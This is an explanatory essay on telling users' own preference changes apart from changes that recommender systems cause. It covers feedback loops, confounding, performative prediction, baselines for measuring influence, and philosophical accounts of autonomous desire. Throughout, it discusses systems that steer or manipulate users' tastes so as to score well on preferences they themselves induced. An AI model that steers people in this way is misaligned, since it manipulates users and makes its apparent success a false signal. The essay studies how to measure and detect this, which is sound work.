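# Separating genuine preference change from preference change caused by the AI itself

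## How a system that learns from people changes what it learns

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as videos, products or news stories, an online service shows each user. Most recommender systems learn from records of what people watch, click or buy, which they use to estimate what each person likes and rank new items accordingly. But people choose mostly from what they see, so the system also affects the behaviour it records. If someone's choices change over a year, part of the change may be the person's own and part may be caused by the system, and the records don't show which is which. Anyone who wants such a system to serve people's preferences has to separate the two kinds of change, because a system that can change preferences can also score well by satisfying the ones it has produced.

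### The loop

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, describe a cycle in which the system makes recommendations, collects users' responses, and retrains, which means fitting the model again with those responses added to the data. The updated model then makes the next recommendations.

In rough outline, a video service's model scores every video by how likely each viewer is to watch or like it, and the service fills her screen with the highest-scoring ones. She watches some, skips others and never sees the rest of the catalogue. Her watches and skips then enter the training data, which gain no evidence in favour of the low-scoring videos because she never saw them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) calls this exposure bias, because a missing click may mean either that the viewer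 did not want the item or that she never saw it. The paper adds that even small distortions compound, since each round of data feeds the next.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports evidence of this feedback loop on one of China's largest short-video platforms. To discourage late-night viewing, the platform promoted short clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, it raised the clips' ranking score between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost ended once a user had received one clip, out of the roughly 400 videos an average user receives in a day. Late-night use was 14.75% higher than among users without the boost, and it was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. The feed also changed, with relatively more games and anime and relatively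 less about books and cars. Luo and colleagues conclude that the clips drew responses the system would not otherwise have collected, and that retraining on those responses changed what it showed afterwards. Random assignment is good grounds for concluding that the campaign caused the changes in use and in the feed, but the retraining step is inferred from the pattern of those changes.

### One year on a video service

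Take an invented service on which true crime makes up 20% of viewers' choices at the start of a year and 35% at the end. The service keeps a log of what it showed and what people chose, and retrains its system on that log every night. Over the year the feed has also come to contain more true crime. At least four explanations fit:

- Viewers changed on their own. A notorious trial filled the news, people grew curious, and the feed followed them.
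- The system changed the viewers. Months of true crime at the top of the screen gave them a taste for it that they would not otherwise have.
- The feed changed and the viewers did not. A viewer who picks at random from what is on the screen will choose 35% true crime from a feed that is 35% true crime, whatever she likes.
- The system found a taste that was already there. Some viewers would always have enjoyed true crime, and the service took until this year to offer it to them.

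In each of these cases, the share of true crime rises in both the feed and the viewers' choices, and the log looks much the same. In the last two, the feed leads viewers to choose more true crime, but the cases differ in whether the extra titles suit viewers better than the ones they replaced.

Ashton and Franklin (2022) write in *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* that when a system learns repeatedly from the same people, it becomes difficult to tell whether it has learned something about its users, whether the users have changed or learned something, or whether it has taught them to behave in a way that serves its objective. In the slides for their talk, they say that nobody can know whether the system is doing a really good job or has altered its users' preferences until it appears to be.

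More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Suppose that of the 15 extra points, 6 would have come anyway, 4 come from lasting changes that the system caused in viewers, and 5 come from the feed offering more true crime, whether or not it suits the viewers. The log does not record this split. Estimating it requires, among other things, a randomly chosen group of viewers whom the service keeps off the system.

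### Preference, belief, habit and behaviour

A preference is what a person would choose or rank higher. Others can't observe it directly and can only infer it from what she does (revealed preference) or what she says (stated preference). Her behaviour depends on her preferences, beliefs, habits and available options, so a change in any of these can change her behaviour.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) tests several common recommendation methods on simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes are fixed at the start, so only their behaviour can change. When a system trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike and then drifted back. When it retrained at every step, the choices became more alike than they would have been under recommendations that matched each user's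 true tastes, and users gained nothing from the extra similarity. An observer with only the log of choices might have reported that tastes were converging.

A recommendation can change what a person chooses by changing her beliefs about an item rather than her tastes. For example, a viewer who expects a documentary to be dull may watch it after a prominent recommendation convinces her otherwise, even though she enjoys the same things in documentaries as before. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films. The study randomly divided the 750 films that the site rated most suitable for each user into films it could recommend, films it only asked the user's opinion about, and films it left alone. Over six months, users watched about 3.0% of the first group, 1.4% of the second and 1.2%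 of the third. When users were very unsure about a film, a recommendation reduced their uncertainty and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) collects such expectations because a record of choices cannot distinguish a viewer who avoids a film out of doubt about its quality from one who knows that she dislikes such films.

In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave people at a campus cinema popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. Everyone liked the stale popcorn less. People who rarely ate popcorn at the cinema left more of it, but those with a strong popcorn habit ate about 63% of the box either way. In a meeting room, with music videos instead of film trailers, the habitual eaters also ate less of the stale popcorn. The result is usually taken to mean that the cinema triggered the eating and liking had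 little to do with it. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* suggests another explanation, that a film may feel incomplete to these people without popcorn, so eating even stale popcorn gives them something they want. Habit is therefore not always easy to separate from preference, even in an experiment, and the same problem arises with a viewer who opens the true-crime row every night before bed.

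A person's *preference* has changed if her ranking moves while her options, information and surroundings stay the same. Ashton and Franklin cite an experiment in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly altered the record of preferences that participants had just given. Participants often shifted their views to match the false record. A profile page that labels a viewer a true-crime fan could plausibly have a similar effect, though the experiment did not test that.

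People's behaviour can therefore change without their preferences changing, but the new behaviour can later change their preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that preferences shape behaviour and that behaviour often produces new preferences. A viewer who watches true crime in spring only because it is at the top of the screen may be looking for it by autumn.

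### Observing an action and setting it

Whether the system caused part of the rise depends on a counterfactual that nobody can observe, namely what the same viewers would have chosen that year if the service had done something else. Comparing viewers who were shown a lot of true crime with viewers who were shown little doesn't solve the problem, because a recommender shows true crime to people it predicts will like it. Their taste then affects both what they see and what they choose. A common cause like this is called a confounder, and it makes two things move together beyond any effect of one on the other. Chaney and colleagues use the term "algorithmic confounding" for cases where the recommendations themselves create the confounding.

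Some invented figures show how far this can mislead. Half of the viewers are true-crime fans and half are not.

| | Choose true crime if the service shows it | Choose true crime if it does not | Share of the group to whom the system shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 50% | 40% | 90% |
| Others | 15% | 5% | 10% |

Showing true crime raises the chance of choosing it by 10 points for both fans and non-fans. But nine in ten viewers who saw it are fans, while nine in ten who did not see it are non-fans. In the log, 46.5% of those who saw it chose it, compared with 8.5% of those who did not, a gap of 38 points and nearly four times the real effect.

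Standard notation distinguishes the two quantities. P(choose | show) is the probability of choosing true crime among people the system showed it to, here 46.5%. P(choose | do(show)) is the probability if the service showed it to everyone regardless of taste, here 32.5%. The "do" means that someone sets the recommendation from outside, which, as Krauth and colleagues explain, removes the influence of its normal causes, such as the viewer's past behaviour. Randomization does this in practice. If a coin flip decides who sees true crime, the groups that do and don't see it contain the same proportion of fans, apart from chance, so comparing how often each group chooses it gives the correct effect of 10 percentage points.

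Real services show similar gaps. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) estimates that Amazon's recommender caused only about a quarter of the clicks on its recommendations; the other shoppers would have reached the product anyway. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model of two million American Netflix users to compare the chance that a viewer watches a title the system recommends to her with the chance that an average viewer watches it without a recommendation. Of the difference, 51.3% came from the first viewer already being more likely to watch the title, 41.9% from the system targeting people who respond strongly to the recommendation, and only 6.8% from the effect of showing the title to an average viewer.

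These figures favour the explanation that the system finds existing tastes, but they do not settle the true-crime case. The Netflix model covers 35 days of viewing and takes as given the tastes each viewer has developed through her viewing history, which earlier recommendations helped shape.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A recommender's score is a prediction about a person, and acting on it can change the outcome. Researchers call this performative prediction. The effect can make a prediction come true or prove it wrong, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. A model predicts that a visitor will like a video, so the platform displays it prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. A traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, so drivers switch to it and it fills up. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish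 and Susnjak, 2025) describes a case with higher stakes, in which a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges her a higher interest rate, and the heavier payments can push her into default.

In the terms of the previous section, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats putting a predictive model into use as an intervention, a "do", on the people whose outcomes it predicts. Ordinary machine learning leaves this out and assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner replace the fixed source with one that depends on the model. Write D(φ) for the data that people produce while the current model φ is running, and D(θ) for the data they would produce under a new model θ. The new model's average error once it is in use is then

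Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term on the right is its error on people as they behave now, and reducing it is learning in the usual sense. The bracket is the change in error that comes from people behaving differently under the new model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing this part steering. A video service can predict its viewers better by understanding them or by making them more predictable, and the total error does not show which it did. (Whether training rewards steering depends on the objective that the designers choose.)

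Accurate forecasts are therefore no evidence that a system isn't influencing people. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that one can always efficiently find predictions that influence outcomes and still pass strict calibration tests. A forecaster is calibrated if events it rates 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

### When the learner ignores its own influence

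The usual way to train a recommender is to pool all the data so far and fit the model as though each round were independent of the last. Krauth and colleagues show that this gives biased estimates of preference, since each round of recommendations depends on earlier responses. In their example, one viewer likes drama and horror, and another likes drama and science fiction. By chance the system offers both of them drama first. Both rate it highly, so the system offers more drama, which they also rate highly. Both viewers rate honestly, but the system treats them as having the same taste because it never showed either of them the films on which they differ. A system that sometimes recommended at random would eventually offer science fiction to both, and their ratings would differ. Random recommendations would also include many films they did not want, so few services would accept them as a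 general remedy.

On the true-crime service, the mistake favors true crime. In the training data, the 5 points that came from the feed and the 4 that came from changed viewers look the same as the 6 that would have come anyway. The retrained model counts all 15 as demand and ranks true crime higher, viewers choose still more of it, and the next round of data appears to confirm the ranking. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that under certain conditions such retraining settles at a stable point, where the model is the best available for the data that its own use produces. They compare these points to echo chambers because the data give no reason to change the model, even if a different model would do better once people had responded to it.

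The standard check can miss the problem as well. Developers usually test a new recommender on part of the log held back from training. But the old system shaped that part too, and Chaney and colleagues point out that such a test favours systems that resemble the old one. A replacement that offered less true crime could fail the test even if it suited the viewers better.

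## Deciding what counts as the system's influence and what counts as genuine

The claim that 6 of the 15 points "would have come anyway" leaves out what the service would have done instead. It might have shown everyone a random selection, kept last year's software or closed down, and viewers' tastes could have developed differently in each case. Anyone measuring the system's influence therefore has to choose a baseline first. Even an exact measurement doesn't show whether the new tastes are the viewers' own.

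### Influence relative to what?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build the comparison into their definition of influence. They describe a person at each moment t by a state θₜ, which fixes how she would rate anything the system might do. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the system chooses its actions, and the inaction policy, π_noop, always does nothing. Over H steps the person passes through a sequence of states. Her natural evolution is the probability distribution over those sequences when the system does nothing:

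P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

A policy influences her if it gives a different distribution:

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

Because the comparison covers whole sequences, timing matters. If a viewer develops a taste for true crime in March and would otherwise have done so in December, the system has influenced her, even though her taste at the end of the year is the same either way. It has also influenced a viewer who would have tired of true crime by autumn if the feed hadn't kept her interested. Her taste is the same in December as in January, so comparing only those two dates would show no change.

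The definition determines only whether the system influenced a preference, but a service's operator usually also wants to know by how much. The 4 points in the true-crime example are a difference between averages, which can miss influence when changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the feed makes ten viewers like true crime more and ten others like it equally less, the average stays the same even though the system has changed all twenty.

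Carroll and colleagues include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences in the state θ, because current methods of learning what people want cannot separate them. By this definition, the system influences a viewer even when it changes only what she believes about a film. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change in what she values, but they don't settle where the boundary between the two lies.

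Most of the difficulty is in defining the inaction policy. A robot can stand still, but a video service has to show something. Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction is hard to specify in practice, but defend the idea as useful for theory. Where nobody can say what inaction would be, they advise more caution about influence.

### Five baselines

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | When it is available | How it can mislead |
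|---|---|---|---|
| No system | The whole effect of having the service | When some people go without it, by choice or by lot | They may use a rival's system instead |
| Random feed | The effect of selecting items for people at all | In simulation, or when a service will show some users random items | It is a strange experience in its own right |
| Chronological feed | The effect of ranking items by anything other than date | Where the platform offers one, or an auditor can rebuild it | It favours whoever posts most |
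| Last year's version | The effect of the latest changes | While the service can still run the old software | Both versions may push people the same way |
| The person's starting preferences | All change since the start, whatever its cause | When someone measured them at the start | It blames the system for changes that would have come anyway |

*No system* is the closest to Carroll and colleagues' definition, but people who give up one service usually do something else with the time, which may include using another service. Suppose a viewer would have gone to a rival that also promotes true crime. Her tastes might have developed in the same way there, in which case the induced shift is zero even though this service's feed changed them. Zero is the correct answer if she wants to know whether cancelling her subscription would change her. A regulator who wants to know how recommenders affect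 people in general needs a comparison in which the rival's system is also off, and no single company can run that experiment.

Using a *random feed* as the baseline requires choosing what to draw it from. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) proposes, as a default for auditors, a feed drawn uniformly at random from a pool of content that depends on the user. On the video service, the pool might be the whole catalogue. If a tenth of the catalogue is true crime, about a tenth of the random feed will be too. But producers may have made more true crime because the recommender rewarded it, in which case the baseline already contains some of the influence it is supposed to reveal. Some viewers might also find a random feed so irritating that they leave, and those who stay would not be typical.

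Auditors of social media mostly use a *chronological feed* as a baseline. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares X's ranked "For You" feed with its chronological "Following" feed. It uses Huszár and colleagues' amplification ratio, which compares how likely people are to see a given kind of post in each feed. In the audit's version, 0% means that the post is equally common in both. Every account in the audit browses both feeds, so its activity in one may affect what the platform shows it in the other and make the comparison less reliable. The ratio also describes only the feed and doesn't measure anyone's tastes.

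Ordering by date isn't neutral either. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed of the accounts a user follows, in which each account receives attention in strict proportion to how much it posts. Simple feeds also differ from one another. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) compares a reverse-chronological stream of everybody's posts with a feed limited to creators the user follows. In the general stream, most items received moderate exposure. In the follower-only feed, far more items reached at least one person, but each reached fewer people. An auditor could therefore find that a platform amplifies an item relative to one of these feeds and reduces its exposure relative to the other. The two feeds gave much the same result for creators, because differences between their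 many items average out.

*Last year's version* is the easiest baseline for a company to use, since it can run the old and new software side by side. The split into 6, 4 and 5 points assumes a different baseline, in which viewers browse the same catalogue without the recommender. Suppose last year's recommender would have produced 3 of the 4 points of lasting change. The new system's induced shift is then 1 point relative to last year's version and 4 points relative to no recommender. Both figures are correct, but a company that looks only at the smaller one can miss change that builds up over time. Ten yearly updates could each add a point, and each would look harmless compared with the version before it.

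*Starting preferences* are a suitable baseline when only the system could have changed. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) follows automated accounts with assigned interests, such as gaming or food. One of its baselines is the rate at which each account met matching videos early in its run, before TikTok had noticeably begun to favour them. The other is the average of these early rates across accounts with a single interest. Because an automated account's interests are fixed, a later rise is good evidence that the platform adapted to it. Human viewers' interests can change for other reasons, such as a trial in the news. If the service compared December's tastes with January's, it would count the 6 points of change that would have happened anyway as its own influence.

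Some people choose a baseline based on what a user has agreed to, rather than on what would have happened otherwise. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* uses the content a user has consented to see as the baseline feed, on the view that a platform has no authority to sway her much further than that. Distance from such a baseline measures how far the platform has gone beyond her permission. That may be worth knowing, but it doesn't measure how much the platform changed her.

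Every baseline involves some influence. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review work from psychology, economics and the study of tools and media, and conclude that "systems which structure interaction are never neutral". The sensible baseline is an alternative that somebody could really choose, and it should be stated beside every estimate. A company deciding whether to keep an update would compare it with last year's version. A school deciding whether to buy a tutoring program would compare it with whatever its pupils would otherwise have, which may be a human tutor or no tutor.

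### Who caused a change, and who can own it

People who call a change in preference "genuine" may mean that the system did not cause it. They may also mean that the person can claim the new preference as her own, so that others should treat it as hers when they decide what to give her. A change can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other, as an example from Carroll and colleagues shows.

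Nobody can judge from a causal model alone, even a complete one, whether an AI system's influence on a person is desirable. Suppose a system exposes a man named Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, but only for as long as the exposure continues. The old Bob wants the system never to show him such material, and the new Bob wants it always to. Most people will side with the old Bob. Yet Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story can fit the same states, transitions and numbers and make the influence look desirable. In this story, the system coaxes Bob into exercising. He hates the idea, comes to love exercise once he is doing it, and lapses as soon as the coaxing stops. Many people will now side with the new Bob.

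*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, includes rules for deciding when a conversation has distorted a user's value judgments. The distortion must come from the AI's influence in that conversation, so regret or confusion that comes from other people, therapy or religious life does not count. Genuine learning does not count either, nor does help in putting into words a value the user already held. If the AI corrects a factual mistake and the user's values adjust as a result, that is also not distortion, even though the AI caused the change.

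Crossing the two questions gives four cases.

| | The person can own the change | The person cannot own the change |
|---|---|---|
| **The system caused it** | A tutor awakens an interest | A feed breeds a compulsion |
| **It would have happened anyway** | Growing up | Resignation to poverty |

A tutoring program that leaves a pupil fascinated by prime numbers has changed what she wants, and a school might buy it for that reason. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main purpose can be to influence their users.

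The compulsion has the same kind of cause, but the person relates to it differently. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* uses the term "alien desire" for a motive that drives behaviour like any other but seems to come from outside the self. The person typically doesn't regard it as part of herself and tries to keep it from controlling what she does. A viewer who deletes the app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Monday may have such a desire, even though her viewing log would look like an enthusiastic viewer's.

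People's preferences change as they age, even without a recommender system. Kanwal and Tran cite research that found adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, while older adults care more about meaningful relationships. Few people would say a sixty-year-old's preferences aren't her own because she didn't have them at sixteen.

People can also become resigned to poverty without a recommender's influence. Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholars who don't take preferences at face value when they formed under inequality, such as women's preferences about paid work, care or speaking up for themselves. Someone who has never been able to afford training may stop wanting a better job. If a job-recommendation system learns this and offers her only what she now asks for, it hasn't changed her preferences.

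The table shows a problem with the simplest remedy, which is to measure the induced shift and subtract it. A system that did this would discard the pupil's love of prime numbers and keep acting on the job-seeker's resignation.

### Sour grapes

Separating genuine preference changes from those the system caused requires a standard, and philosophers have proposed several. In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, cannot reach them, and declares them too green to eat. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), uses the fox to challenge utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one that does most for people's welfare, here understood as getting what they want. On this view, keeping the grapes from the fox does not reduce his welfare, since he thinks them sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he cannot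 have them. Elster asks why the satisfaction of wants should settle what is just when the wants "may be shaped by a process that preempts the choice". He uses the term *adaptive preferences* for preferences that people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get.

A recommender can change preferences by leaving things out. Suppose a video service stops offering subtitled films. After a year without them, a viewer who used to enjoy them decides they were always hard work. Her satisfaction scores are excellent, but the service cannot use those scores to defend the omission, because the omission produced them.

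A harder case is a runner whose knee gives out. She takes up swimming, comes to love it, and a year later says that running was never much fun. Like the fox, she now thinks less of what she can't have. Yet it would be odd to tell her that her love of swimming isn't really hers. The main objection to Elster's idea starts from cases like this. Nearly everyone fits their hopes to their circumstances, usually without noticing and often to their benefit. Elster himself uses the prayer for serenity to accept what one cannot change as his chapter's epigraph. If adaptation were enough to discredit a preference, much ordinary contentment would be discredited too.

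Elster's reply is to separate the fox from a person who deliberately shapes her wants to fit her possibilities, which he calls character planning. That rescues the Stoic, but it doesn't help the runner, who planned nothing and simply drifted into the pool. A narrower version of the test does better with her. It condemns a preference only if its real explanation has to stay hidden from the person who holds it. Once the fox sees that the height of the trellis is his only reason for calling the grapes sour, he can't go on believing that they are. The runner can admit that she swims because of her knee and enjoy the water just as much. (Her verdict on running might not survive the admission.)

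The narrower test has a drawback. A poor woman who knowingly trains herself to like cheap food passes it, because nothing about her taste is hidden from her. The preference may well be her own, but that doesn't show that her poverty is harmless.

### Christman's historical test

The philosopher John Christman builds a general account on the same idea, that whether a desire is a person's own depends partly on its history. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he grants that everyone's values come from influences of some kind, so influence alone cannot disqualify a desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions in Christman's original test for whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire. First, she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Second, her lack of resistance did not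 come from anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

At that point the test judged the process that formed the desire, and Christman soon saw a difficulty with that. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, he observes that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of the crotchety teacher who taught him. He would have resisted the lessons, but the love of playing is surely his.

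Christman's later version, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, removes the problem by asking whether a person would disavow the *trait* if she knew how it had developed. She can think her upbringing was too strict and still accept who she became. Disavowing a trait, in his sense, means feeling it as an outside force and wanting to be rid of it, so she can pass the test without wholeheartedly approving of the trait. She must also be able to change the traits she rejects. An addict who sees his addiction clearly but cannot overcome it is not autonomous.

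Christman applies the test to a woman devoted to revolutionary activities who discovers that her devotion exists only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If the discovery would make her disavow the cause, her devotion is not autonomous. But more effective conditioning might leave her grateful to her kidnappers even after she heard the whole story, and the test could then count her devotion as autonomous. Christman had recognised this danger in 1991, when he noted that conditioning can be strong enough for people to identify with a desire even after they learn its source, and that manipulation can make an entire life coherent.

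Christman answers that the reflection must itself be free of distorting factors, such as drugs, torture, intimidation, or an education that leaves little chance to raise questions or reach independent conclusions. The woman's gratitude doesn't count if the torture guaranteed it. This gives the right verdict, but someone has to decide which influences distort reflection, and the woman's own opinion can't settle that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) describes the worry as a regress, in which each act of reflection needs a further one to validate it. Most replies stop the regress by setting conditions on how the reflection takes place or what caused it. Such conditions matter for a recommender that shapes what people read about recommenders, because it can influence how they reflect on its effects.

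Critics also object that the test is too easy to pass. A reviewer of Christman's later book *The Politics of Persons* complains in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that a person who never asked how she should live could be fully autonomous, provided that she would not have been alienated from her commitments if she had asked. The reviewer wants at least some actual reflection. Christman has pointed out that reflection can do harm. If one partner in a long relationship announces that she has been reconsidering its value, she may do damage even if she has decided to stay. Requiring actual reflection would also disqualify many settled and harmless desires, whereas, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, a plausible account of basic autonomy must count most adults as autonomous.

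Mikhail Valdman holds that a desire's origins are irrelevant, and that it becomes a person's own only when she deliberates and decides it is worth keeping and acting on. *Autonomy and History* argues that it is too demanding to require such a decision, or to require proper origins, because many autonomous desires have neither.

The choice between these standards changes how the 4 points are classified. Suppose a viewer acquired her taste for true crime from months of seeing it at the top of her screen, has never thought about it, and would not mind learning where it came from. The taste is her own by Christman's test, but not yet by Valdman's. Stricter views, which the Stanford Encyclopedia groups under "substantive independence", require a person to be free of outside constraint while she forms her desires, whatever she thinks of them afterwards. These views can explain what is wrong with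 resignation to poverty even when the person would endorse it. Critics reply that such views count people as autonomous only if they live in ways the theorist approves of.

### Where measurement meets the standard

Once the service has chosen a baseline, a well-run experiment can show how much lasting change the recommender caused in its viewers as a group, in this case 4 of the 15 points. More data would make that figure more precise, but the service would still need a normative standard to decide whether to honour the new taste. It could use one of the standards above or ask what a better-informed version of the viewer would want.

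The choice of standard also determines what else is worth measuring. Someone who follows Elster will want to know what the feed left out and whether viewers regain their old tastes when that material returns, while someone who follows Christman will want to tell viewers how the service came to promote true crime and then ask whether they still want the taste. The answers would be evidence, but they could depend on how the questions are asked. Kanwal and Tran review findings that the wording and order of questions change the preferences people express, and they conclude that asking is itself an intervention.

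Christman's test also requires a viewer to judge how her own taste developed, but a group experiment can't show whether the feed caused it. Suppose the 4 points mean that 4 viewers in every 100 acquired a taste they would not otherwise have had. The experiment shows that there are about 4 such viewers without identifying them. The service could truthfully tell a viewer that its feed has given some people a taste for true crime, but it could not tell her whether she is one of them.

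## What behaviour logs can and cannot reveal

After choosing a baseline, a service has to estimate what its viewers would have done under that baseline. The obvious place to start is the log of what it showed and what people chose, which it already has and which may cover millions of viewers over several years. A larger log makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't help the service decide between two explanations of the year's viewing if both would have produced the same log.

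### Identification and overlap

*Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) calls a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely. If several values fit that distribution equally well, the quantity is unidentifiable, and more data of the same kind will never determine which one is right. Identification always depends on assumptions, which rule out some of the values that would otherwise fit.

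The invented fans and non-fans from earlier show what identification usually requires. An analyst who knows who is a fan can compare like with like. To find out what would happen if everyone saw true crime, she takes the rate at which each kind of viewer chose it when the service showed it, and averages the two rates in the viewers' true proportions:

P(choose | do(show)) = P(choose | show, fan) · P(fan) + P(choose | show, other) · P(other)

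Among viewers who saw it, the rate is 50% for fans and 15% for others. The two groups are the same size, so the average is the 32.5% from earlier. The same calculation for viewers who did not see it gives 22.5%, so the correct effect is 10 points.

The calculation works only if the analyst has recorded everything that influences both the feed and the choice. It also needs *overlap*, meaning that every relevant kind of viewer has some chance of receiving each action the analyst is comparing. Suppose the service shows true crime to every fan and to nobody else. In the log, fans choose it 50% of the time and the others 5%. Because every fan was shown it, the analyst can't tell from the log, however many rows it has, what fans would have chosen otherwise. They might have chosen it 50% of the time anyway, in which case showing it has no effect on how often they watch it, or 5% of the time, in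 which case the feed accounts for nearly all of their viewing.

Recommenders tend to give viewers with the same history much the same feed, because they compute each feed from that history. To remove confounding, the analyst has to compare viewers with the same history, but their feeds hardly differ. Cheng and colleagues add that a long history contains so many variables that few viewers match on all of them.

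### Two explanations for one slope

A small model shows the problem more exactly. Let x(t) be a viewer's taste for true crime in week t, in points above her usual level, and let u(t) be the extra true crime in her feed. Suppose, generously, that her viewing reveals her taste exactly, so that the log contains both. Her taste follows

x(t) = a·x(t−1) + b·u(t−1) + noise

where a is how much of her taste lasts from one week to the next by itself and b is the influence of the feed. The feed responds to her taste by the rule u(t) = 0.5·x(t). Putting the rule into the first equation gives

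x(t) = (a + 0.5·b)·x(t−1) + noise

An analyst who plots each week's taste against the previous week's can estimate only the sum a + 0.5b. If the slope is 0.9, the data fit a = 0.9 and b = 0, meaning the viewer's taste lasts by itself and the feed has no effect. They fit a = 0.5 and b = 0.8 equally well, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Adding the feed as a second variable doesn't help, because the feed is always exactly half of the taste.

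The two explanations differ on what would happen without the feed. Suppose news of a trial raises a viewer's taste by 10 points. With the feed running, both predict that 9 points will remain after one week, 8.1 after two and 7.3 after three. If the feed stopped responding to her, the first explanation would predict the same numbers, while the second would predict 5, 2.5 and about 1.3. The log fits both explanations, so the shift caused by the feed after three weeks could be either zero or about 6 of the remaining 7.3 points.

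### How memory in the feed separates them

Cheng and colleagues prove that an analyst can sometimes escape this trap even if the service never randomizes anything. They treat the platform as engineers treat a thermostat, as a controller that keeps adjusting to what it measures, and ask how much its last action changed what people consumed next:

E[x(t) | do(u(t−1) = u)] − E[x(t) | do(u(t−1) = u′)]

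The effect is the average consumption that would follow if someone set the feed to u, minus the average if someone set it to u′. *Causal Inference out of Control* (2023), the first version of the paper, called this effect the *steerability of consumption*.

Their solution relies on outside events that change what people watch, such as news or a new trend, and on a platform whose response carries some memory. Memory is plausible in a recommender, since designers often keep it from overreacting to the latest clicks. In the small model, it takes one extra term in the feed rule:

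u(t) = 0.5·x(t) + 0.1·u(t−1)

Suppose two viewers, Ana and Ben, have the same taste this week. Ana has followed the trial since last week, while Ben noticed it only this week.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Taste last week | 10 | 0 |
| Feed last week | 5 | 0 |
| Taste this week | 10 | 10 |
| Feed this week | 5.5 | 5 |
| Taste next week if a = 0.9 and b = 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Taste next week if a = 0.5 and b = 0.8 | 9.4 | 9 |

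Ana and Ben have the same taste but different feeds, which is the overlap that the first rule made impossible. If Ana's taste next week is 0.4 points above Ben's, the analyst divides 0.4 by the 0.5-point difference between their feeds and gets b = 0.8. She can then use Ben's 9 points to get a = 0.5. Real data is noisy, so she would need many such pairs, and the weaker the memory, the more she would need.

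The comparison depends on outside events in both weeks. Last week's events gave viewers different histories, and this week's brought some viewers with different histories to the same level. If nothing had happened this week, each viewer's present taste and feed would both follow from last week's taste, and the two would again vary together exactly. Cheng and colleagues prove the general result without assuming that effects are linear. Outside events in two consecutive periods are enough, provided that they can push consumption to any level and that the platform responds to them. An event in only one period is generally not enough.

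If the effects are linear, one shock can be enough to tell the two explanations apart, provided the analyst watches for longer. If the trial moves a viewer 10 points above her usual level, she is 9 points above it a week later under either explanation. After another week, she is 8.1 points above it if the feed does nothing, but 8.5 if b = 0.8, because part of the feed's first reaction persists. Without the memory term, she would be at 8.1 either way.

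### What the method assumes

The model is *Markovian*, meaning it assumes that this week's taste and feed contain everything about the past that matters for next week. That assumption fails if Ana is a lifelong fan and Ben is a passing visitor, because her taste would outlast his whatever the service showed them. If that alone left her at 9.4 and him at 9, the analyst would report b = 0.8 for a feed that had no influence.

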